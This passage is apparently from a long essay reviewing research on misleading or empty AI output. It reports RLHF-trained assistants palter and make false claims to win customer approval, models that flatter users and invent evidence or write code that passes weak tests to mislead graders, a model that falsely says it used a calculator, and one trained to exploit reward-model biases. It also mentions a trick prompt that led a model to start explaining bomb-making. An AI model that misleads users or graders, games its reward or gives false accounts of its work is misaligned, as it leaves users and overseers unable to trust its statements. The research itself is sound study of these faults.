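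| Empty rhetoric | A car that "combines style, charm, and adventure" | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 | 0.11, then 0.08 |
| Paltering | A fund's strong past returns, with its high risks left out | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 | −0.49, then −0.89 |
| Weasel words | "Studies suggest our product may help" | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 | −0.15, then 0.04 |
| Unverified claims | Much faster deliveries by drone, with no evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 | −0.58, then −0.53 |

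Empty rhetoric is the closest of the four to slop. It rose by about 40 points in the shop but had no detectable effect on what customers bought. Unverified claims and paltering were harmful, and paltering became nearly twice as harmful after training. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained assistant recommended the cheapest one, said it "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and popularity. Everything it said about the machine's design was true, but it didn't mention that the list gave no filter type for that model, or that another model certainly had the right filter.

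Paltering is also hard to detect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could still mislead people when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories using only true claims. A fact-checker who checked each sentence would have found nothing to flag. The model was following instructions, though, whereas nobody had told the shop assistant to mislead anyone.

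The labels are less precise than the numbers make them look. Paltering requires an intention to mislead, which o3-mini had to guess from the text. Its instructions listed "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so an assistant that didn't know whether a product had the feature could get that label for honestly saying that it might. This may be one reason weasel words did customers no measurable harm after training.

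People also found the faults hard to identify. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each combination of fault and reply, and their agreement was barely above chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least eight in ten people agreed. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning first, and about nine in ten endorsed it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants. The judge's verdicts therefore seem fairly reliable in clear cases, but many cases weren't clear, much as the three copy-editors found with slop.

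### Away from the shop

The rises were far smaller outside the shopping scenarios. BullshitEval, which Liang and colleagues wrote, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, and the political test covers opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. Llama 3 had been trained to please customers buying household goods, so these results mainly show how far a habit learned in one setting carries over to others. Rises of 4 to 10 points suggest that it carries over weakly. A commercial chatbot learns from ratings on a much wider range of conversations, and neither set of figures shows how large the effect would be there.

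Prompts alone could produce effects of a similar size. In the most striking case, Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, and all four faults became more common. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 points in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the shop training had added in Llama 3 on the same test. Many BullshitEval prompts already create similar pressure. One makes the chatbot a salesperson for a used car with engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini disclosed the misfires, then suggested that they might be "an easy fix for someone handy with cars". Both the model's training and the instructions it was given contribute to a reply like that.

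Asking models to reason step by step before answering didn't make them more straightforward. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 points and paltering by 11.5. Most models used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning may simply help a model plan a fuller sales pitch. Most of these models reasoned only because a prompt told them to, unlike current models that have had long training on problems with checkable answers.

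Neither kind of prompt significantly changed the Bullshit Index, which was already 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o. (The published correlations, such as −0.48, don't match these indices unless divided by ten.) The test could hardly have produced low indices. It used only scenarios in which the model's instructions stated a drawback, such as a fund's high risks, and compared its belief in the drawback with whether the model disclosed it. A model that had taken in its instructions should believe nearly all of these statements. When beliefs hardly vary, they can't correlate strongly with anything, and a model that disclosed every drawback would have no index.

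### Agreeing with the user

Users often say what they think is true, and agreeing with them is then the way to please them. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured how often reward models would encourage it. The experiment added wrong suggestions to factual questions, in the style of "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections.

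On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the remaining prompts, it made correction more common. Optimising for approval therefore favoured the truth on most of these questions, which makes it hard to argue that approval has no connection with accuracy. But it still rewarded a mistake on about a third of them, which is a large share.

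The theory behind the experiment also predicts which facts training will affect most. For a given difference in reward, the change in sycophancy is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. That product is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2 per cent of the time. Training should therefore have little effect on a fact that the model states consistently whatever the user thinks, and the most effect on one that it already states inconsistently. The paper also conjectures that raters who wrote the questions themselves will reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, because they may hold the misconception themselves. If that is right, ratings from a chatbot's own users are particularly risky to train on.

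Sycophancy can also increase without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief.

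Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some obvious explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that they still had the information they failed to give, though nobody measured their internal beliefs. The experiment shows that a friendly manner in the example conversations is enough to make a chatbot less accurate. The distinction between learning from examples and learning from ratings also applies to uniform prose, where much of the loss of variety happened before preference training began.

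### When the grader can't see the facts

The shop experiment used simulated customers throughout its training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how real people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. RLHF hardly improved the model's accuracy, but people accepted its wrong answers much more often, with the rate rising from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent under one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent under another. In a second test, ten students had ten minutes to check computer programs written by the model. They passed 29.6 per cent of the faulty programs it wrote before RLHF and 47.9 per cent of those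 it wrote afterwards.

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument, about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, which the person checking it cited as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote were harder to read, and often passed the few simple tests the students thought of while failing many others.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. In about 87 per cent of cases, the model hadn't seen enough of the story to know the answer. The reward model hadn't seen any of it. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering,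 accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the study with people, but they have a good case that the original figures overstate what ordinary RLHF does.

The faulty version still shows what happens when neither the writer nor the grader can tell which answer is right and only the argument can be improved. DeVilling ran no experiment for *The Polite Liar*, but his claim that RLHF rewards a good impression rather than accuracy fits the results from the truncated stories well. It is harder to reconcile with the corrected experiment, where the reward model could read the story and evidently rewarded correct answers. The claim therefore seems to hold only for questions the grader can't check, which could make up a large share of a commercial chatbot's training.

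The shop experiment is much better evidence of a gap between belief and claim, despite its small models and simulated customers, because the shop assistant had the stock list in its prompt and contradicted it anyway. The model in the story experiment had read only a fraction of the story, so it had no answer to report and was guessing and defending the guess.

The Bullshit Index treats a hesitant yes and a flat yes the same, so it misses a calibration problem that DeVilling raises. A model that answers 50 questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, readers can't tell from the wording that each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

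Another of his examples is less convincing. A user asked for code using "the hypothetical library FastJSON", and the chatbot supplied some, adding that the library was much faster than Python's standard one. Inventing the code was reasonable, since the user had called the library hypothetical, but the claim about its speed had no basis.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones have improved on at least one related task. Arena describes BullshitBench as a set of 100 questions built on nonsensical premises in fields such as medicine and finance, with three other models judging whether the replies challenge the nonsense. *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, in The Stack, reports that models before late 2025 accepted such prompts at least half the time. Later Claude models objected more than 90 per cent of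 the time, while GPT and Gemini models did so less often. Arena's comparison of more than 80 models suggests that the skill comes from particular training choices, since neither size nor more reasoning reliably produced it. If so, training can remove a model's tendency to go along with users as well as create it. But the benchmark doesn't measure belief, and a model could learn to challenge odd questions while still overselling products.

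A test from October 2026 comes closer to comparing the information models have with the answers they give. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes telling versions of Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen to answer truthfully, to lie or to bullshit. All three chose the correct answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time when told to be truthful, so they clearly had the information. Each behaved differently when told to bullshit. They generally wrote the least reasoning when telling the truth and the most when lying or bullshitting, depending on the model.

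## What researchers have found inside the models

Liang and colleagues inferred the shop assistant's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Other researchers examine a network's activity while it writes, and sometimes alter that activity to see whether the answer changes. They have found causes of some invented answers, mostly in small or older models.

### Features, probes and attribution graphs

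At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and every layer of the network reads this list and adds to its values. The final list determines the probability of each possible next token. A feature is a pattern in the network's activity that goes with something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". Researchers often look for patterns rather than single units because they think one unit can do several unrelated jobs.

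A probe is the simplest way to look for a feature. To build one for truth, a researcher records the list of numbers, h, for many statements labelled true or false. The researcher then fits a list of weights, w, so that

p(true) = σ(w · h)

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, where σ is the same function that converts reward-model scores into odds. The weights define a direction in the activity. To find out whether the model uses the information that the probe reads, the researcher has to push the activity along that direction and see whether the output changes.

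An attribution graph is more ambitious, because it tries to trace the steps that led to one token. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of the network with a trained substitute made of 30 million features that people can often interpret. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features raised or lowered one another's activity, dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

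The substitute is imperfect, so a graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, which researchers test by intervening in Haiku itself. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, although the graph shows that Haiku has such a link as well.

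Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

### A default of not answering

One of those successes concerns a made-up answer. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku replied with an apology that it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

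The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format switches on, so Haiku's default is to say it can't answer. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When Haiku was asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal.

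Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features while Haiku was answering the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". The circuit is evidently only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

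The same circuit can also fail when researchers haven't altered it. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, it declined to answer. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined the question about Karpathy too. The features had apparently responded to a familiar name rather than a known answer, and Haiku then produced a plausible title.

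Haiku's circuit is close to the check that Fisher found missing from chatbots, but it responds to whether the person is familiar, while Fisher's definition requires some assessment of whether the statement is true. The librarian's question might cause a similar error, since lending libraries are a familiar subject even though her library's losses are not. These experiments were about people's names, so the comparison to her question is an analogy.

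An answer is also hard to stop once it has begun. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a trick prompt that got Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and Haiku refused only when it began the next sentence. A similar mechanism may make a chatbot finish naming a paper once it has started.

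### Other models, other defaults

Some models answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined 147. It declined only questions about things more recent than its training data, and answered every question about older facts, however obscure. When asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor.

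Refusals had a clear internal cause, a feature that represented the word "As", which opened nearly all of them ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). Adding this feature just before the model began to write changed the first word to a refusal opening in all 30 wrong answers that Kazei tested. Only about a third of them became refusals, and the rest still went on to give an answer. Making the model start with "As", without changing its internal activity, had much the same effect. Strongly subtracting the feature turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers.

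Kazei searched 32,768 features and found no such marker for wrong answers. The features most associated with them concerned topics and phrasing. The feature set captured only about half the variation in the model's activity, so the search could have missed a marker. But the result fits a simple account in which Qwen answers by default unless a recent date prevents it, and produces wrong answers the same way as other answers, but without the necessary fact.

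Another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it didn't get right. Kazei attributes the difference to training done after the base model was built. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a common pattern in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that nobody could answer from the information available, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before each model wrote its first word, they calculated

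Δ = z_answer − z_decline

where z_answer is the model's raw score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer, and z_decline is its score for the likeliest token that would begin an admission of ignorance. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the declining one. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases.

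Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did respond to the difference, but it was still above zero for 27 per cent of them. Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5 per cent. The components they class as favouring an answer tend to be in earlier layers than those they class as favouring an admission of ignorance. They conclude that the later components often act too late and too weakly to correct the earlier ones. Amplifying the later components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but it also raised refusals of questions the models should have answered from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent.

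One result does not fit this account well. Removing the components that supposedly favour answering made the models switch from declining to answering far more often (31.7 per cent) than from answering to declining (3.4 per cent). The procedure labels a component by whether its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so some of these components may detect answerable questions rather than promote answering every question.

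The stronger finding is that the models didn't fully use the information they had. A small separate classifier that read only these components made the right choice about whether to answer in 81.4 per cent of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the models did. A classifier that read the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the models. The first classifier's improvement also held on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on.

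### Three ways to write out a sum

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Haiku wrote out its working on arithmetic problems. These cases show more directly how what a model writes can differ from what it does.

| Problem | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | A correct calculation using the square root of 64 | Features for that calculation |
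| The cosine of 23423 | An answer that it attributed to a calculator | No sign of any calculation |
| The cosine of 23423, times 5, from a user who had got 4 by hand | A cosine of 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5 | The 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5 |

The researchers call the middle case bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, and the last one motivated reasoning. Haiku had no calculator, so its written account was false whether or not its value for the cosine was correct. This resembles the bullshitter Frankfurt describes, who misrepresents what he is up to. But nothing in the graph shows an intention to mislead, and Haiku can describe its methods wrongly even when it has no reason to mislead. Anthropic reports that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but when asked how, it describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It may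 have learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations while developing a different way of doing it.

The evidence for motivated reasoning is better than the evidence for bullshitting. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new one. When they did the same with the square root of 64, Haiku still found 8. This is nearly the test that Stokke and Fallis proposed, and in the hard problem Haiku's working followed the hint rather than the facts. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 was close only because the user's hint was nearly right.

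The evidence that Haiku was bullshitting is that Lindsey and colleagues found no calculation, but their method often misses things. They acknowledge that Haiku may have been doing some computation they couldn't see. For instance, it might have favoured values near 1 and −1, which are the most likely cosines of a random number. They also chose artificial problems and had a good idea of what they would find. They can't explain why Haiku paid attention to the hint, because their method doesn't trace what causes attention, the part of the network that moves information between words.

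### How far truth probes reach

A model can disregard the truth of a sentence only if it has some way of detecting whether the sentence is true. Early probes suggested that models often do. In 2023, several groups trained classifiers on models' internal activity that separated true statements from false ones. The following year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a single direction in that activity that could do this across different topics and kinds of sentence. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some of the 2023 classifiers failed when the statements contained the word "not".

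Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, help explain that failure. They trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, a probe could almost perfectly separate true from false versions of their simplest statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes mislabelled almost all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Only probes from the middle layers onwards worked on both kinds. The early probes had apparently picked up something about how the sentence was phrased.

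Another limit appeared with harder statements, such as the true claim that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The score is the chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different form. Probes also did well on a single arithmetic operation and much worse on sums with two or three. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact changed the direction almost completely.

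Poulis and colleagues conclude that these directions are reliable mainly for factual recall. That makes it risky to treat one probe as a measure of belief in general. The researchers looked only at the last token of each statement and only for simple, linear patterns, so models may represent harder truths, such as whether a sum is right, in some other way.

A separate question is whether a model represents that its own answer is about to be wrong. Many studies report probes that predict this with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. Kazei points out that a program could often make the same prediction from the question alone, for instance because questions about recent years are hard. When he compared his probes with programs that saw only the question and its category, most of the probes' advantage disappeared. In Qwen3-1.7B, using the model's internal activity improved predictions by 2.4 percentage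 points, which is within the noise.

On a set of questions called PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B's internal activity added 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Llama kept most of this advantage when Kazei tested the Llama probe on other sets of questions. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is bigger than Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei suspects that later training does, which would mean that a developer can influence how much information about a model's reliability is present in its internal activity.

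### Directions for a whole manner

Truth probes begin with labelled statements. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, begin with behaviour. As *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) explains, a researcher gives a model some instructions that bring out a trait and others that inhibit it, and subtracts the average activity in one set of answers from the average in the other:

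v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding α times v to the model's activity at every token strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors could be used to predict and control changes in a model's character after training on a narrow task.

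*Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as inventing details "to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative". This is a fair description of a bullshitter, including the motive. A vector made from instructions to behave this way shows that a model can adopt the manner and that a researcher can turn it up or down. It doesn't show that the same pattern causes an ordinary mistake about Karpathy's papers. To establish that, someone would have to find the pattern active before the mistake and prevent the mistake by removing it.

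Later work has extended the method to other models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows four traits through the training of the base model OLMo 3 7B, with a replication on Apertus 8B. The experiments on internal polylogue include a larger model, with 14 billion parameters. When the researchers added an "arbiter" vector, the model stopped reasoning once it had committed to a solution, but this trait was neither hallucination nor sycophancy.

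Changing a model's behaviour with a vector doesn't show that the model normally relies on that vector, because different vectors can have similar effects. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-made vector in Gemma, and 98 per cent as much in Qwen, though they pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-made one. Kazei likewise found three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, that all made Qwen open with a refusal. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) mentions a mathematical result by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors aren't uniquely identifiable.

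### The search for a common cause

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, come closest to proposing a single mechanism for the faults that critics call bullshit. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They then measured how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed to its layer's output, and fitted a classifier that uses only the most useful neurons, at most 35 in every 100,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, these neurons identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.4 per cent for the same number of random neurons. Their accuracy was 96.7 per cent on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on those questions was only 43.1 per cent, worse than guessing.

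Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), rely on misleading information in the prompt, drop a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. There were some dips, and smaller models changed more than larger ones. Gao and colleagues call the common tendency "over-compliance". If they are right, a chatbot invents answers for much the same reason that it flatters users, since both give people what they asked for. The neurons also predicted wrong answers in the base models, so dialogue tuning probably didn't create them, though it may have changed what they do.

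An independent test supports the prediction better than the mechanism. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters. The neurons they selected also identified wrong answers, very well in biomedicine but only modestly on general web questions. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model were closely correlated with neurons that weren't selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different set. The classifier had apparently picked representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons.

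Switching the neurons off also had little effect on accuracy. On trivia questions it fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent when random neurons in the same layers were switched off. The difference is statistically significant but small, and accuracy should have risen if the neurons were causing wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues didn't repeat the tests of false premises and flattery, so the claim about over-compliance is still open.

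Other results point to several causes. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to wrong numbers and others to swapping one person or thing for another. Haiku's error about Karpathy came from a mistaken signal that it knew the answer, whereas Qwen3-1.7B needed no such signal to answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's working came from the user's hint. These are mechanisms for particular failures, in the sense that changing something specific changed the behaviour roughly as predicted. A general tendency to comply might still underlie some of these failures, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the individual circuits.

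### Information that the model doesn't use

If a probe finds that a model represents a statement as false, and the model outputs the statement anyway, this doesn't show that the model had the truth available and was indifferent to it. The pattern that the probe reads may have no influence on the next word, either because later layers can't use it or because it comes too late. It might also influence the answer but be outweighed by a stronger influence, or the model might be using it to produce the opposite answer, which would be closer to lying.

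Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the model's representation of the truth. If what the model claims changes too, the claim isn't indifferent to truth. An unchanged claim is indifferent in roughly Stokke and Fallis's sense, provided the researcher has changed the right thing. Kazei tried something similar by pushing Qwen along the direction that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This didn't produce more right answers, and pushing the opposite way had much the same effect. He admits that this conflicts with reports of such steering making models more truthful. The result may only mean that his probe found a direction the model doesn't use.

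Haiku passes this test on the decision to answer, because changing its estimate of what information it had changed whether it answered. That is evidence against the view that chatbots in general take no account of truth. Haiku's error about Karpathy looks like an honest misjudgement followed by a guess, as if the consultant had wrongly thought he remembered the loan records and then supplied a likely figure. The models that Nguyen and colleagues studied responded too weakly to whether a question was answerable.

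Failing to use available information doesn't excuse a speaker. The consultant who never opened the loan records was bullshitting, even though the records were in the building. The classifier's results on the ten models' activity show that the information was usable in their case too. But the consultant could have opened the records, and it isn't clear that a network could have done anything other than what its layers computed. Gunkel and Coghlan could therefore still object to the comparison.

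Researchers also choose the names for what they find, and those names may be inaccurate. The Karpathy case suggests that "familiar name" might sometimes be a more accurate label than "known answer". Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match internal patterns to everyday psychological terms are too fragile, and recommends combining them with severe tests of behaviour in many settings. To justify the label "indifference", a feature would have to predict what a model says when its information changes, in shops and libraries as well as on trivia questions.

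### Is there a circuit for padding?

The nearest parallel to padding in Lindsey's work comes from a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to have a fault. They first trained it on fictional reports about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. It learned to add things nobody had asked for. After a one-line poem, it usually added a rhyme about having written a poem. After a list of law schools, it reminded the user to vote, or to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime.

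Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the biases described in the reports. It was active in all 100 short chats tested, whatever the subject, but in only one when the same messages were given without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. The share of answers mentioning the emergency services fell from 42 to 6 per cent, and the share reminding people to vote fell from 56 per cent to zero. The list of law schools came before the part that changed, so the useful content was unaffected.

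This shows that needless additions can have an identifiable internal cause, which can be a general tendency to write what a reward model would score highly. The model even exploited biases that its training had never directly rewarded. But ordinary chatbots aren't trained on descriptions of their reward models' faults and then trained to exploit them, so their padding may not work in the same way. Even in this model, the habit of recommending chocolate as an ingredient for soup came mainly from connections that ordinary cooking features had acquired in training, with only a weak contribution from the bias features.

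Models also have features for style, but these don't always control it. Kazei found that features for official-sounding language and for apologies were active during refusals in Qwen. Amplifying the apology feature, even strongly, never made the model begin with "Sorry". A feature that is active during bland prose might likewise accompany the blandness without causing it.

The librarian's answer would also be harder to study than a reminder to vote, because the padding replaces a useful answer instead of adding to one. If researchers suppressed whatever produced the sentence about engaged communities, the chatbot might give a figure from real records, admit that it had none, or invent a survey. Only the first two would be an improvement, but counting stock phrases wouldn't distinguish them from the third.

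## Whether changing the training or the task removes the fault

If an explanation of empty or unfounded prose is right, removing the supposed cause should reduce the fault. Researchers have tried changing when people rate an answer, whose preferences the scores reflect and what the model has access to while it writes. Most were trying more to improve a product than to test a theory, so they often changed several things at once.

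### Rating the purchase instead of the pitch

The shop assistants that learned to oversell got their ratings before the customers found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues reasoned that an early rating reflects how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and that an assistant can raise that expectation by misdescribing the goods. In their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer buys and how it turns out, and the simulated customer rates the service only after learning the outcome.

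The two kinds of rating correspond to different averages of U, the value of the purchase to the customer:

- foresight value = the average of U over the outcomes the customer expects after the conversation
- hindsight value = the average of U over the outcomes that a separate simulation produces

On the shop's scale, an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when the cheapest one was £400 scores 0.8.

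Suppose the cheapest television has a 30 per cent chance of offering the 8K resolution the customer wants. If the assistant says so, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. If the assistant convinces the customer that the chance is 90 per cent, the customer buys the television. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. The exaggeration therefore raises an immediate rating and lowers a later one.

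The simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the assistant no reason to distort the facts, because what the assistant tells the customer doesn't change the simulated odds. But the errors can still do harm. If the simulated chance of 8K were 60 per cent, the purchase would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would favour a sale that the customer was likely to regret.

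With hindsight ratings, Llama 2's customers still became more satisfied as training went on, but the average value of their purchases ended up positive instead of negative. This happened even when the customers learned only part of the outcome. One conversation was about three televisions, none of which had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

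Llama 3 showed the same contrast when it recommended restaurants and advised students on courses. Real people also made better choices with the hindsight-trained assistants and were more satisfied with them. The hindsight-trained assistants did better than the others on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, even though some of the assistants had trained only on shopping.

This is good evidence that approval caused the shop assistants' extra false claims. Both versions started from the same model and learned by the same methods, so text prediction can't explain the difference between them. But hindsight changes both what raters know and when they rate. A customer who saw the stock list before rating might have penalised the false claims just as reliably, so the improvement may come from the extra information rather than the delay.

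Rating answers in hindsight seems less likely to remove padding. Empty rhetoric became much more common in the shop without measurably affecting what customers bought, so a rating based on the purchase would do little to discourage it. The method is also hard to apply to the librarian's question. She would have to wait a year to learn how many tools had gone missing, and the total would depend more on her neighbours than on the chatbot's answer.

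### Giving credit for "I don't know"

If models guess because the scoring rewards it, training that scores a wrong answer below "I don't know" should make them admit ignorance more often. The direct test is to train copies of one model with and without the penalty and count their guesses on questions they can't answer. In Kazei's comparison of small models, Llama declined to answer more readily than Qwen. He attributes this to Meta's training against confident mistakes, but the comparison is a less direct test because the two families also differ in their training text and in many other ways.

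Making a model more likely to decline questions isn't enough to remove the fault. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that make a model decline, unsupported answers fell by about ten percentage points, but unnecessary refusals rose by almost as much. Rewarding "I don't know" answers could work better if it taught the model to use the information the researchers found in its internal activity about whether a question is answerable.

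A penalty for errors might also encourage padding. A chatbot asked a short factual question can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline, but in a longer answer it can also write something safe and uninformative. A grader that subtracts points for false statements will seldom penalize "Clear policies help to reduce losses", so a chatbot could avoid the penalty by replacing invented figures with platitudes. To prevent this, the scoring would have to reward useful information as well as accuracy.

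### Learning from editors

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' bias toward vague answers by training them on corrected comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, instead taught a reward model to judge writing quality by training it to score professional writers' edits of AI text above the originals. An edit shows what was wrong more precisely than a choice between two answers does. Someone who prefers one of two unrelated paragraphs may have liked its facts, tone or length, whereas an editor usually keeps the subject and changes the writing.

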